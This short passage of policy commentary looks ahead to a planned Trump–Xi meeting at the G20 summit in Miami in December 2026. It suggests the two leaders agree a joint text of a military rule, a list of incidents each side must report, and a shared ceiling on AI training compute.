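As of 5 December, Trump and Xi plan to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Agreeing on a joint text of the military rule, or on a list of incidents that each side must report, would make their existing promises more useful. A shared ceiling on training compute would be their first joint limit on what either country can build.
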